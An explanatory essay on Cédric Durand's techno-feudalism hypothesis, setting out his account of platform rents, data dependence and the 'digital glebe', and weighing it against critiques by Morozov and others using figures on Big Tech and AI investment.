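# Cédric Durand's techno-feudalism critique of digital platforms and AI

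## Who is Cédric Durand, and what does he claim?

Cédric Durand (born 1975) is a French economist and a professor of political economy at the University of Geneva. He is best known for his hypothesis of techno-feudalism, according to which large digital firms earn a growing share of their income by controlling things that people and other firms cannot do without, rather than by producing for a market. In this they would resemble medieval lords, who lived on what they took from the peasants on their land. His critics dispute the word "feudal", and some of them think ordinary capitalism explains everything he describes.

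Durand wrote his doctoral thesis on the Russian metal industry after the Soviet collapse. He taught in Lyon and Paris before moving to Geneva in 2020. The New Institute's short biography, *Cédric Durand*, places him in the traditions of Marxism and the French regulation school, whose economists study the institutions that keep capitalism stable for a few decades at a time and how those institutions break down. He has worked mostly on global production and finance. In *Fictitious Capital*, he treated the rapid expansion of finance as a symptom of the declining power of the economies of the Global North. The book's subtitle is *How Finance Is Appropriating Our Future*, and the idea of appropriation, or drawing income from work done elsewhere, returns in his later writing on technology.

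Durand also drew up proposals with Razmig Keucheyan and Stefano Palombarini for a French left that breaks with neoliberalism. The three place particular responsibility for this break on the left party La France insoumise. Verso Books presents the proposals on its site.

Durand (2020) set out the hypothesis at book length in *Techno-féodalisme*, which La Découverte published in Paris under its Zones imprint. A Spanish translation followed in 2021, and in September 2024 Verso published David Broder's English translation, *How Silicon Valley Unleashed Techno-Feudalism* (Durand, 2024). In its summary of the English edition, Verso states that "we have regressed into the age of techno-feudalism". Durand is usually more careful. He titles his central chapter "The Techno-Feudal Hypothesis" and concedes at its end that his diagnosis raises more questions than it answers, although a few pages earlier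 he calls the big digital services, without qualification, fiefs that nobody escapes. In a later reply to critics in *New Left Review*, he credited them with helping him refine his theses. Polity announced a further book, on putting the same technologies to other uses, for October 2026 (Durand, 2026).

### Profit, rent and the lord's share

Durand's argument relies on a few economic terms, including surplus, which is the part of a year's economic output left after keeping workers alive and equipment running. In the Marxist account he follows, the surplus exists because people work longer than it takes to produce their own livelihood, and somebody else keeps the difference.

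Profit is what a firm has left from its sales after paying its costs, and Durand distinguishes two sources of it. A firm may organise production and so add to the surplus, or it may take income from others. It can take a cut of a surplus that others have produced, or take from households directly, as a lender does when it collects interest on a consumer loan. Durand calls this second kind of income rent. It comes from controlling something others need, with little involvement in production, as when a landowner lets a field. Company accounts record both kinds as profit, so they don't show which one a firm relies on, and this makes the hypothesis harder to test than it looks.

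Intangible assets are productive assets without physical form, such as software, databases, patents and brands. Durand gives the example of a vinaigrette, which takes a recipe as well as oil and vinegar. The recipe is the intangible part, and any number of cooks can use it at once without wearing it out. Similarly, one person using a search engine to look up the boat from Dakar to the island of Gorée does not stop another from doing so, whereas two people cannot both buy the same second-hand bicycle. Copying and sending information used to be slow and expensive, which limited this kind of sharing, but the price of a computing operation has fallen by a factor of 100 billion since the middle of the twentieth century.

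Under feudalism, broadly, peasants farmed land held by lords. The peasants owned their tools and animals and largely decided how to farm, but serfs were not free to leave and owed the lord labour or payments. The lord could enforce these obligations because he was also the local judge and controlled the local armed force. Under capitalism, an employer organises the work and the surplus arises in the course of it, whereas a feudal lord took no part in the work and collected his share separately. He also had little reason to improve production. Competition forces a capitalist to invest or go out of business, but a lord could demand more from his peasants or seize a neighbour's land, and he spent much of the proceeds on war and display. Durand relies heavily here on the historian Robert Brenner, who explains the long stagnation of medieval farming this way.

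In 1971 the economists Douglass North and Robert Thomas described the lord's share as part of a contract rather than a seizure, since peasants received protection and justice in return for their labour. Durand rejects this. Villages lay outside the castle walls and there was limited room inside, so the lord could choose whom to protect. A family that fled had to carry tools and enough food to last until the next harvest, then clear new ground, and would probably end up under another lord anyway. Durand thinks "contract" is the wrong word when leaving is that hard. A map service or a search engine also gives its users something useful in return, and on his reasoning, whether the exchange is fair depends on how hard it would be for them to leave.

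### Where the word came from

Durand took the term "techno-feudalism" from the rulebook of a role-playing game, *GURPS Cyberpunk*. On 1 March 1990, US Secret Service agents searched its publisher, Steve Jackson Games, in Austin, Texas, and seized three computers, two laser printers and the book's manuscript. They were investigating its author, Loyd Blankenship, because a telephone company had noticed a copied file about the 911 emergency system on a server he ran. The case came to nothing, and the book got a lot of publicity.

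Its section on economics describes a future in which corporations have grown tougher in response to a tougher world. Workers promise them service and loyalty in exchange for protection, an attitude "sometimes called techno-feudalism", and the unregulated corporations band together into near-monopolies. In *From Cyberpunk Dystopia to the Techno-Feudalism of Today*, an extract from the English edition, Durand (2024) lists some real-world parallels. For instance, the effective tax rate on multinationals fell from over 35 per cent in the 1990s to under 25 per cent in the second half of the 2010s, and businesses spent more on lobbying. He adds that "These considerations do not prove anything" and treats them as pointers to start from.

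He is right not to rely on them, because a lower tax rate is compatible with many accounts of capitalism, most of which don't involve feudalism. The game's version of the idea also differs from his. Blankenship imagined employees bound to the company that shelters them, while Durand is mainly concerned with users, drivers and other businesses, most of whom are not employees. Both versions describe attachment to a private power that is hard to leave.

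### The Silicon Valley consensus

Before making his own argument, Durand criticizes a rival account he calls the Silicon Valley consensus, a name that comes from Michael Piore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The name refers to the beliefs that growth comes from innovation, that innovation comes from entrepreneurs, and that governments should therefore remove obstacles for start-ups and make sure successful entrepreneurs can keep their gains. These beliefs guided economic policy in rich countries from about 2000.

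Durand traces the beliefs to California, where part of the 1960s counterculture, which hoped computers would free individuals from big organisations, allied with business and the Republican right. In 1994 a conservative foundation with money from technology and media companies issued a manifesto, *A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age*. Its four signatories predicted that government would shrink, perhaps by half, but they still wanted it to energetically create and defend private property in cyberspace, including property in ideas. By 1997 the Clinton administration, which had campaigned on a traditional industrial policy for the computer business, had adopted much the same view in its plan for electronic commerce.

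Durand says the closest thing to an official version is the record of a July 2000 workshop in Paris at the OECD, the rich countries' economic organisation. The participants wanted to know why the American economy was booming. They credited "creative destruction", Joseph Schumpeter's term for the process by which new firms and methods drive out old ones, along with flexible labour markets and a large financial system, which move people and money quickly to the newcomers. They also credited patents and secure property rights, reasoning that nobody will innovate if rivals can wipe out the reward too soon. Durand says this last point leads to a policy of strict intellectual property and low taxes on capital.

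Emmanuel Macron's wish in 2017 for France to become "a start-up nation" is an example of this way of thinking. Durand objects that about nine in ten start-ups fail, and that a country cannot tolerate that failure rate the way a rich investor can.

### Five paradoxes

He then sets the promises against what happened and finds that each one turned into something close to its opposite.

1. Start-ups became monopolies. Investors put up with many failures only because a success can grow enormous, and economists at the International Monetary Fund found that firms' mark-ups in advanced economies rose by 39 per cent between 1980 and 2016, mostly after 2000.
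2. Promised autonomy became tighter control at work. Order pickers in Amazon's warehouses follow a synthetic voice step by step and speak the quantities back, which supplies the data for their own evaluation.
3. Intangibles concentrated activity in a few places. The 1994 manifesto had promised that people could live further from crowded cities, but much of the knowledge behind new ideas passes between people who meet, so creative work clustered and rents and inequality went with it.
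4. Innovation came without growth. In 2000 Microsoft was the only digital company among the world's ten most valuable firms and by the end of 2019 there were seven, yet over the same years growth in output and productivity slowed.
5. Policies meant to free entrepreneurs did not remove the need for the state. Europe took the Californian story at its word and gave up steering its industries, while the United States, China and South Korea went on doing so and pulled ahead in digital technology.

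These claims are not equally strong. On monopoly, Durand grants that competition intensified in the last quarter of the twentieth century. He thinks believers in the consensus mistook the unsettled early years of a new technology for a permanent feature of computing. But the same reasoning could apply to today's giants, which another wave of technology might unseat. Durand answers that, across these waves, each person's work depends more and more on everyone else's, a trend Marx called socialisation, and that this favours ever larger units. This is a reasonable reading of two centuries of industry, but it does not show that any particular firm will last.

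In the fifth paradox, Durand criticises how Europe directs public money for research at least as much as how much it spends. Darcillon (2023), in *Digital Serfs*, a review of the French edition, takes the paradox to be that Europe's pursuit of free competition led to less public money for research, even though public money had built Silicon Valley. The point about Silicon Valley is well founded. In the 1960s the American military bought most of the new semiconductor industry's output, and the economist Mariana Mazzucato has traced the internet, the touch screen and satellite positioning to public programmes. On Europe, Durand points to France, which replaced its large sectoral projects with a tax credit for research. The credit cost around €5 billion a year between 2008 and 2014 and let companies decide what to spend it on. Most studies, he reports, find that it did not lead them to do more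 research.

Durand's broader evidence for European decline is weaker. The European Union's share of world output fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 16.9 per cent in 2018, while North America's fell from 27 to 18.5 per cent. As Durand says, the rise of China accounts for a good part of both declines. Timid industrial policy is only one of several possible causes of the EU's larger decline.

The rest of Durand's argument depends on the fourth paradox, which has drawn a serious objection. Philippe Aghion, a leading theorist of growth through creative destruction, accepts that innovation has sped up without showing in the growth figures, but he thinks this is mainly because statisticians are slow to register the value of new products. Durand replies that better measurement would not reverse the slowdown. He adds that much of what is useful about digital technology never passes through a market.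 Wikipedia replaced encyclopaedias that people used to buy, so output fell while readers gained, and most users of a search engine pay nothing for it. He notes that statisticians prefer to count such gains as welfare rather than productivity. If that is right, people can be noticeably better off while the market economy stays sluggish.

By Durand's account, the economy grew slowly while the top companies' share of it grew anyway, which leaves the source of their income to be explained. Had the new economy delivered the growth its promoters expected, their wealth would need no special theory, since they would have helped enlarge the economy and kept a large share of it.

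## How do platforms turn data and dependence into income?

Durand begins his explanation of platforms' income by asking why so few firms control so much of the digital economy. One of the two causes he gave in an interview with Velásquez (2025), in *Desborde reaccionario del capitalismo*, is that the best points for collecting data are scarce. A search engine records what people want to know when they want to know it, and a navigation app records where they are driving. Few services can do this, and Durand compares the first firms' control of these points to the concentration of land. He thinks firms have already turned practically everything they could into data, so new entrants have to look for what is left.

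The other cause is that a firm spends heavily to write a program or build a database, but then serves each additional user at almost no cost, so its average cost keeps falling as the service grows. Factories' unit costs also fall as they grow, but only up to a point. On Durand's account, digital firms hold something scarce, as landowners do, but unlike landowners they can extend it at almost no cost.

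Data is not scarce in the way land is. Nobody can make more land, but anyone with access to a record of searches or journeys can copy it, so firms have to keep their records private to make them scarce. New points for collecting data also appear, as when Google launched Google Maps in 2005. Google was already a large company by then, which fits Durand's account better than a start-up's success would have.

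Durand calls what these firms control the means of coordination: the data, the algorithms, physical equipment such as data centres and cables, and the skills to run them. The phrase adapts Marx's "means of production", the tools and materials that workers need to make things. People and firms use the means of coordination to find each other and arrange their dealings. Amazon, for example, connects buyers with sellers they would not otherwise have found. Contretemps' *Coordonner pour dominer. À propos de Technoféodalisme, de Cédric Durand*, a review of the French edition, traces Amazon's power to its position where flows of information cross, whereas an industrial capitalist's power comes from being able to pay production costs up front. Durand calls a few firms' lasting control over knowledge and data that others need "intellectual monopoly".

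### Four kinds of rent

Durand and William Milberg, an economist at the New School for Social Research in New York, worked out four ways in which intellectual monopoly yields rent. *Intellectual monopoly in global value chains* (Durand and Milberg, 2019) deals mostly with manufacturing and retail. A global value chain is the sequence of stages, from design to sale, that a product goes through in different firms and countries, usually under the control of one firm such as Apple or Nike. Durand's book applies the same four rents, under slightly different names, to digital platforms, as Darcillon sets out.

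**Intellectual property.** A patent lets a drug company stop others from making a compound that they could copy cheaply. The formula is scarce only because the law restricts its use. Durand and Milberg call the resulting income a legal IP rent, a category that also covers income from copyright and trademarks. American software, music and drug companies lobbied for stricter rules abroad, and in 1995 the World Trade Organization adopted minimum standards for its members. In 2016 rich countries received $323 billion in international payments for intellectual property, compared with $3 billion for low- and middle-income countries. Some of these payments probably reflect tax planning, since companies like Apple have moved their intellectual property to low-tax countries such as Ireland, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it.

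Durand and Milberg answer the argument that innovation needs patents by arguing that stricter protection has not helped poorer countries to innovate. They cite a study of 94 countries from 1965 to 2005, which found that stronger rights had at best no significant effect on how sophisticated developing countries' exports became. This is a good argument against imposing the rules on poor countries, but it doesn't show how much research the drug companies themselves would do without patents.

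Economists call a market a natural monopoly when only one firm can profitably serve it, typically because the initial investment is huge and running costs are low. A railway line is the standard example. Durand and Milberg apply the idea to the firms within a single value chain. Apple gave up its factories in Colorado in 1996 and California in 2004, and firms in China and elsewhere now do its manufacturing. Apple kept control of nearly every other stage, including the technical features of the parts and improvements in how suppliers make them. Each firm's work is worth more when combined with the others', and because Apple does the combining, it can keep a disproportionate share of the gain. Suppliers accept Apple's conditions because they want access to its customers.

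"Monopoly" is a strong word for this, since Durand and Milberg admit that one firm rarely coordinates a whole chain. Around 2000, for instance, parts makers such as Bosch and Valeo took over a good deal of design and engineering from the carmakers they supplied. Often a few large firms seem to bargain over the rent.

The third rent, the **intangibles differential**, arises because design, software and brands cost little to extend, while every additional physical unit adds to manufacturing costs. Durand and Milberg illustrate this with curves, but an example with invented numbers is more direct. Suppose a designer spends 10 million on a product and has no further costs, while a manufacturer spends 10 on each unit it makes. Each receives 12 per unit sold.

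| Units sold | Designer: income, cost, profit | Manufacturer: income, cost, profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 12m, 10m, 2m | 12m, 10m, 2m |
| 2 million | 24m, 10m, 14m | 24m, 20m, 4m |

At sales of 1 million units, the designer and the manufacturer earn the same profit. When sales double, the manufacturer's profit doubles but the designer's rises sevenfold, which lifts the designer's share of their joint profit from 50 to 78 per cent. This happens even though neither has raised its price or changed how it treats the other. Durand and Milberg think this helps explain why Nike does better than the factories that make its shoes, and Nespresso better than coffee growers.

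The example assumes that the designer still gets 12 per unit after its average cost has fallen to 5. A rival with an equally good design that took over those sales could charge 8 and make 6 million. Something has to keep the rival out, such as a patent or a well-known brand, so the third rent usually depends on one of the others. If sales instead fall to 500,000, the designer loses 4 million while the manufacturer still makes 1 million, so some of the designer's gain in good years is a reward for taking that risk.

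The name comes from David Ricardo's nineteenth-century theory of land rent. Ricardo argued that the price of grain has to cover the cost of growing it on the worst land in use, so the owner of a better field, where growing it costs less, keeps the difference. The parallel is loose, because Ricardo's fields all grow the same crop, whereas a designer and a manufacturer do different jobs.

Ownership of intangible assets is very uneven. According to SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, the 1 per cent of firms with the largest holdings increased them from $1,612 billion to $8,859 billion between 2004 and 2023. The holdings of the bottom half grew from $13 billion to $36 billion. Sorting firms by the size of their holdings guarantees some gap, but the top group's holdings also grew about twice as fast. These figures can be hard to interpret because company accounts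 often count goodwill, the premium a firm pays when it buys another, as an intangible asset. A large holding may therefore reflect takeovers as much as knowledge.

Walmart collects data on about a million customer transactions an hour and from more than 17,500 suppliers. Each supplier can look up the sales of its own products, which helps it plan, but Walmart can see every supplier's sales, production plans and product designs. Durand and Milberg argue that the firm with this overview learns fastest how to improve things, and that the improvements strengthen its position at the centre of the supply chain. They call this benefit a data-driven innovation rent.

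Other firms in a supply chain understand that they could lose business if they don't control the data. Siemens puts sensors in the machines it sells, and in 2016 its chief executive, Joe Kaeser, warned that customers with their own data might ask why they still needed Siemens.

This is the hardest of the four to call a rent. If Walmart uses its data to keep shelves full and waste less food, it is running its business better, and most economists would call the result an ordinary profit from innovation. Durand and Milberg call it a rent because suppliers and customers generate the data, but Walmart can use them in ways the suppliers can't, since it designed the information system and has more bargaining power. A firm could plausibly earn both profit and rent from the same database.

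### The logic of access

A supplier may have to accept a lead firm's terms to reach its customers, but most people who use a search engine have signed no supply contract. Durand (2022), in *Scouting capital's frontiers*, explains their position by a "logic of access". When someone buys a bicycle, the exchange ends with the sale. Someone who uses a navigation app usually pays nothing, but driving along the suggested route sends back location data that the app needs to direct other drivers. Durand sees the same pattern when a supplier enters its stock in Walmart's information system, and the data in that system then determine the supplier's orders.

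More users provide more data, which improves the service and attracts more users. Durand concludes that the dominant search engine performs best because it is dominant. This also gives the firm a reason to offer access free or on good terms. A firm's services can also use data from each other. Google, for example, can learn from someone's emails or calendar where they are going and tell them about the route before they ask.

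The loop probably weakens at some point. A map service that already follows millions of phones in a city would learn little about traffic from a few thousand more. But a newcomer with no phones to follow would struggle to get started, which is enough for Durand's argument.

Leaving also gets harder the longer people stay. Durand (2020) gives Microsoft Word as a simple example in *Technoféodalisme. Un extrait du livre de Cédric Durand*. He uses it mainly because his publishers, colleagues and students do, along with more than 1.2 billion other people he might want to exchange documents with. Good free alternatives exist, but users can't easily all switch at once, and anyone who switches alone risks sending files that others can't open properly. Microsoft's Office programs brought in $26 billion in 2016, and Durand thinks this had little to do with how good they were.

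Platforms that collect personal data have a further hold on users who have stored years of contacts, search histories, interests and passwords with them. A firm can strengthen this hold by making its service work badly with competitors' services. Durand calls the result the digital glebe, after the land that medieval serfs were not free to leave. The term also applies to software developers. Google lets them build applications on Google Maps, so they get a good map without having to make one. In return, Google gets data on what the applications' users do, and the developers come to rely on its map.

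Uber's drivers, who numbered 3.9 million at the end of 2018, are a more difficult case because they have some real freedom. They drive their own cars, choose their hours and can switch to another app. But they get their passengers through Uber, and passengers value its ratings and quick matching, which no driver could provide alone. Uber also forbids drivers to take down passengers' contact details. Durand argues that drivers can be fairly independent in their daily work and still depend on the platform economically, and that this dependence allows Uber to profit from them. Uber's advantage also comes partly from cheap labour, since treating its American drivers as employees would raise its costs by 20 to 30 per cent.

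How much people depend on a platform varies a lot. Someone can change search engines in a minute and lose at most some quality, while a driver who leaves the only busy app in town may lose most of their income. Durand's image of the glebe fits the driver much better than the search user.

### Why a road toll?

Most users never pay Google or Facebook anything, so their dependence becomes income only when somebody else, in Google's case mainly advertisers, pays to reach them. Durand says profit in the data business is unusual because it depends on the social space a firm controls, rather than on how many products it sells or how large its mark-up is. He therefore compares the income to a road toll. The owner of a toll road charges people to pass through but has no part in producing what they carry.

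*Amazon, Inc. vs. Walmart Inc* (Morris, Noe and Weber, 2026) reports that independent sellers accounted for 60 per cent of the units sold on Amazon in 2023, and that Amazon typically took a 15 per cent commission on their sales. When one of these sellers sells a lamp for $40, Amazon gets $6. Amazon did not make the lamp or pay for the stock, and it gets the commission whichever competing seller the customer chooses.

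Sellers can pay Amazon extra to store, pack and ship their goods and handle returns. These fees look more like ordinary payments for work, since Amazon needs warehouses and staff to provide the services. Even the commission helps pay to maintain the website, just as a road toll helps pay for the road. The toll comparison explains who can charge and why, but not how much of the charge is rent. To work that out, we would need to know how much sellers would pay if they could use another equally busy marketplace.

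Some writers on digital labour explain platforms' profits differently, as the product of unpaid work that users do by posting, searching and clicking. The Contretemps review argues that Durand's theory implicitly rejects this view. It supports his theory on the grounds that a platform's earnings seem to depend much more on how rare its information is than on how long people spent generating it. Similarly, photographers make money from pictures of celebrities leaving restaurants, but few people would say the celebrities were working.

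### Three retailers

Durand concedes that economists don't yet have the statistics or methods to test all these mechanisms rigorously, so he and Céline Baud followed a few companies over a long period instead. Durand and Baud (2021), in *Making profits by leading retailers in the digital transition*, compared Carrefour, Amazon and Walmart from 1996 to 2019, and Durand and Baud (2023), in *Profit-making, costs, and investments in the digitalization of retailing*, extended the comparison back to 1995. Walmart was the industry leader, Carrefour its main established rival and Amazon the newcomer. They studied each company's financial record alongside how it went digital, to see how much of its profit came from creating value, how much came from appropriating it, and what the company did with the money.

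In his 2022 article, Durand draws two findings from comparing the three companies, which took quite different paths. Walmart stayed profitable while investing less, which he attributes to its digital turn. Amazon opened its services to other sellers so that their sales would help cover its fixed costs, much as extra units do for the designer in the example above. He reads both as signs that income from controlling the means of coordination is starting to replace profit from production and sales.

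Durand's claim about Amazon is convincing, at least as a description of its strategy. Amazon let other sellers onto its site in 2000 and began renting out its warehouses and delivery network to them in 2006. His claim about Walmart is more doubtful. Fortune (2025) reported in May that Walmart's e-commerce division had just made its first quarterly profit, so online sales cannot have kept the company profitable up to 2019. Durand could answer that he means the digital management of its shops and suppliers, and Walmart's data system fits that description. But one would then have to separate the effect of that system from Walmart's other strengths, including its size.

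One reason Walmart gave for the turnaround also had little to do with intangible assets. Its finance chief, John Rainey, said that delivering to five houses on a street costs less per package than delivering to one. This saving comes from using vans and drivers at greater scale. More recent results, from after the period Durand and Baud studied, fit Durand's argument better. The Finance Ghost (2026) notes in *Clicks and mortar at Walmart* that advertising and membership fees supplied nearly a third of Walmart's operating income in one quarter. An advertiser on Walmart's site pays to reach shoppers who are about to buy, which is close to what Durand means by a toll.

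A comparison of three companies can show that a mechanism operates in at least some firms. Because all three are retailers, a change that affected all retailers alike can't explain why they diverged. But the comparison can't show how common the mechanism is, because Durand and Baud picked some of the most prominent retailers in the world. It also can't isolate the effect of digital technology. Carrefour is French and the other two are American, and Durand and Baud themselves say that management strategy and financial policy helped shape the results. With so many differences among three firms, several explanations will fit the evidence equally well.

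### What about MySpace?

Durand acknowledges that the collapse of some platforms is a problem for his claim that users are firmly attached to them. MySpace was the most visited website in the United States in 2006, but Facebook displaced it within a few years. He accepts that a service that grows because everyone is joining can shrink just as fast when everyone leaves, and that this threat forces established firms to keep investing and innovating. He was answering criticism from the writer Evgeny Morozov, who had asked why supposedly idle rentiers would spend so much on research.

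Durand answers that firms invest to build control. They innovate to accumulate data, software and other intangible assets, which give them power over others and so help them accumulate more. He thinks smaller competitors can hardly catch up once a firm passes a certain size, especially if it also owns a great deal of physical equipment. Cloud computing, the renting out of computing power and storage over the internet, needs huge data centres full of specialised processors and about a million kilometres of cable to carry the data, whereas MySpace had no comparable infrastructure.

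This is a reasonable answer for Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It works less well for social networks, whose users can move to a new one if their friends do. Owning data centres also gives a firm little protection against another giant that can afford its own. More seriously, the answer is hard to reconcile with the second of Durand's two causes of concentration, that a digital service costs almost nothing to extend. If that is true, a firm should not need to keep buying land, processors and cable as it grows. If it does need them, its costs resemble those of a railway or an electricity company, and some of what Durand calls rent may be the ordinary return on a very large investment.

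## Is this feudalism, or capitalism investing as usual?

People wouldn't normally call an ordinary return on a large investment feudal, so Durand has to say which part of feudalism he thinks has come back. He starts from a definition by Guy Bois, a French historian of medieval Normandy. Bois wrote in 1976 that a feudal economy combines small individual production, such as a peasant family farming its plot, with a levy that lords impose through political force.

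In his 2022 article, Durand keeps the levy but concedes that the part about small individual production no longer applies, since most people now eat food that others grow and heat their homes from power stations that others run. In *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (2025), he explains that "feudal" refers to relationships of dependence, a blurred boundary between economics and politics, and a drive to gain income by extending control. He thinks it is absurd to ask whether digital technology is taking us back to the Middle Ages.

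A levy backed by force is not enough to identify feudalism, since protection rackets and ancient empires also took one. The historians' definition is also open to doubt. *Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism*, an American Affairs review essay on Durand and two other writers, notes that medievalists have avoided the word "feudalism" for decades. One of them, Susan Reynolds, argued that ties between people of the same rank mattered more in medieval Europe than the familiar pyramid of lords and vassals.

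Durand also calls this change "regressive socialisation", meaning that people depend on each other more but have less say in how they do. Marxists had long hoped that this growing interdependence, which Marx called socialisation, would lead to socialism. The Belgian economist Ernest Mandel argued in the early 1970s that production was coming to rely on the accumulated knowledge of the whole of society, and that private ownership kept most people from benefiting from it. Durand thinks Mandel was right about the interdependence but too optimistic about the result. A delivery driver, for example, relies on location data from millions of other people, but a private company decides what the driver sees.

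Durand takes the pessimistic part of his idea of regressive socialisation from the philosopher Étienne Balibar, who fears that health, care and even feelings will become things to buy and sell until people lose their autonomy. Durand thinks Balibar overemphasises buying and selling, because people who use a search engine don't buy anything from it. But regressive socialisation need not be feudal. Nineteenth-century factories also combined the work of hundreds of people under an owner's control, and Marx considered that the essence of capitalism.

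### Coercion is nothing new

Evgeny Morozov made the fullest case against Durand in a 2022 essay for New Left Review. He argues that a levy backed by political force is normal under capitalism, and he traces Durand's mistake to an old dispute among Marxists. Robert Brenner, the historian Durand relies on, argues that capitalism works through economic pressure, since people without land have to find a job and nobody needs to force them to work. Immanuel Wallerstein thought capitalism had also always taken wealth from poorer regions through coercion and unequal trade. Morozov largely sides with Wallerstein. If he is right, a company's use of political power to collect money is not evidence that capitalism is ending.

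*Mélenchon and Technofeudalism* (Delamangue, 2026) gives the extreme example of Union Minière, a Belgian mining company. When the province of Katanga broke away from newly independent Congo in 1960, the company financed the secession, redirected its taxes to the breakaway government and paid for mercenaries. Google has never done anything comparable, and Delamangue sees no need to call even Union Minière feudal.

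Durand replies that what he calls "re-feudalisation" requires a general retreat from production as a way of making money, not just the use of force. He illustrates this with the Dutch Republic, where finance came to dominate after the prosperous seventeenth century. The Dutch did not become feudal again, because there was no general retreat from production. Their wealthy families helped finance industrial capitalism in England, which became capitalism's new centre.

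This makes the hypothesis clearer but much harder to confirm. Durand's figures come from rich countries, while much of the world's manufacturing has moved to Asia. American Affairs argues that China is more dynamic than the West because it follows capitalist logic more thoroughly. If so, slow growth in Europe and the United States could be another Dutch case. Durand himself says that China's regulation of its technology companies is putting it on a different path, which is hard to reconcile with a retreat across the whole world economy.

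A medieval lord enforced his own levy, whereas Amazon and Microsoft need public courts to uphold their contracts and patents. Governments can withdraw such protection. Delamangue mentions the French national railway, which lost its monopoly when the state let competitors in. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025), which introduces a debate between Durand and Morozov, describes two interpretations of the technology billionaires' presence beside Donald Trump at his January 2025 inauguration. Some people saw private wealth merging with political power, and Durand's analogy needs something like this, while others saw businessmen offering tribute to a stronger state.

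### Spending like Ford or like a lord

Morozov asks why idle rentiers would spend so much on research. Alphabet's annual research and development budget rose from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020, and Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020 while employing over a million people. He adds that Google, Amazon and Facebook had relatively fewer intangible assets than other big corporations, and fewer than they had ten to fifteen years earlier. This fits poorly with Durand's theory, which puts intangible assets at the centre.

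Morozov describes Google as an ordinary producer that makes search results and gives them away so that it can sell advertisers access to the people searching. It can do this cheaply because it doesn't pay the websites it indexes, whereas Spotify has to pay record labels for music. Google doesn't own those websites either, so any company with enough money could build a rival index. But Morozov accepts that Google's data may well yield rent. This concession supports much of Durand's argument, because a rival could copy the index and still lack the record of users' searches and clicks.

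In August 2025, Morozov returned to the subject in *Le Monde diplomatique*. As Durand summarises the article, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon were planning to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure and fighting price wars over AI services. Their income came from selling production equipment to other companies, much as Siemens sells industrial machines.

The Siemens comparison is only partly right. A factory that buys a machine can keep using it if Siemens raises its prices, but a company that rents computing power loses it when it stops paying. Capitalist firms have long leased equipment, so this alone doesn't make the cloud feudal. Cecilia Rikap, an economist who has written with Durand on intellectual monopoly, points to a less familiar difference in *Capitalism as Usual?* (2023). Cloud customers often rent software without access to its code, so they learn little from it, while their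 data may improve the product for its owner. Rikap estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about 65 per cent of the cloud market.

Durand answered in December 2025 that heavy spending is compatible with feudalism. Lords also tried to outdo each other with fortifications, military campaigns and lavish parties. He thinks the AI boom is a similar race, this time for data centres, satellite networks and cloud marketplaces.

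The analogy works if the spending mostly moves customers from one large company to another. Two companies that each build a data centre to win the same client add less to the economy than one would expect from their budgets. But a castle did not increase the harvest, while other businesses can use a data centre to design products or keep their accounts. Whether an investment is predatory depends on how much it helps the people who pay for it, which we can't judge from its size.

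Spending has grown a great deal since. In October 2026, Fortune put planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total of up to $740 billion covers more than AI, but firms that could collect income without investing would clearly not spend this way. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it was spending about two dollars for every dollar it received.

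For now, these figures support Morozov. A company that securely controls something others must pay to use doesn't normally lose money on it, and rivals don't normally undercut its prices. Durand could reply that Amazon and Uber also went years without making a profit while they built their market positions. Low prices today would fit both accounts, so what happens to prices if some competitors give up will be better evidence.

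### Did platforms cause the slowdown?

Durand thinks Morozov goes wrong by looking only at technology companies. If these companies were doing what capitalism does best, their investment should spread through the economy and raise growth, but he finds the reverse. Net private investment, meaning investment minus the wear on existing equipment, collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis in the euro area, Britain and the United States, and had not recovered by 2024. Growth in output per hour worked has been falling since the mid-1990s. In his account, payments to Big Tech reduce the profits other firms can expect, so those firms invest less and productivity suffers.

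He makes two claims here, and the evidence supports one much better than the other. The figures count against the idea that Big Tech's competition has revived the wider economy, but they don't show that Big Tech held it back.

Platforms can't have started the slowdown in productivity growth or the decline in investment, because both began before they existed. By Durand's own dating, productivity growth began to slow several years before Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004. A chart in his 2022 article shows that fixed investment in the OECD countries fell as a share of GDP over the half-century from 1972. Platforms could have prolonged the decline, but that is a more modest claim and harder to test.

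Weak investment may be a cause of the platforms' growth as well as a result of it. In *Quantity to Quality*, a New Left Review interview, the Greek economist and former finance minister Yanis Varoufakis says that governments responded to the 2008 crisis by creating huge amounts of money while cutting public spending. In his account, austerity depressed productive investment elsewhere, so investors bought property and put money into Big Tech. In *Fictitious Capital*, according to Morozov, Durand explained weak investment in rich countries differently, arguing that it was partly an illusion because their companies were increasingly investing in the Global South.

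Durand grants that inequality, finance, international competition and government policy also matter, but he still says the decline is enough to invalidate Morozov's thesis. That claim is too strong, because capitalism also stagnated in the 1930s and remained capitalism. A better test would be whether industries that pay more to platforms and cloud providers cut their investment more than others do. Both of his data series end in 2024, so they leave out the enormous building programme of the two years since.

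Some of the fall in net investment may reflect a shift in spending towards servers and software, which become obsolete much faster than buildings. A company that makes this shift has to replace more every year to maintain the same stock of capital.

Durand also cites figures on the distribution of income. In North America the richest 1 per cent received 10.8 per cent of all income in 1980 and 19.4 per cent in 2020, while in Western Europe their share rose from 8.4 to 11.8 per cent. Income did move upwards, as Durand says. But Europeans use mostly the same platforms as Americans, and the increase in Europe was less than half as large. This may be partly because the platforms' owners are mostly American, and taxes and wage bargaining probably explain much of the remaining gap.

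Profits have become more concentrated among firms as well. In the United States, profits at the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of companies exceed, rose from 2.1 times the median in the 1970s to more than six times by 2017, with most of the change after 2000. That timing fits Durand's argument better. However, he reports that the gap disappears when profits are measured against total assets, including cash and intangible assets. Suppose two companies each have $100 million of buildings and machines, and one makes $30 million a year while the other makes $10 million. If the first also has $200 million in software, brands and cash, and the second has none, both earn 10 per cent on their total assets.

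Morozov could take this as a sign that successful companies simply own more. Durand is suspicious, because the cash suggests they lack good investments and the intangible assets suggest they grow by buying other firms. He has a point about the purchases. The price of a takeover includes the monopoly profits the buyer expects, so a normal return on that price can hide a rent.

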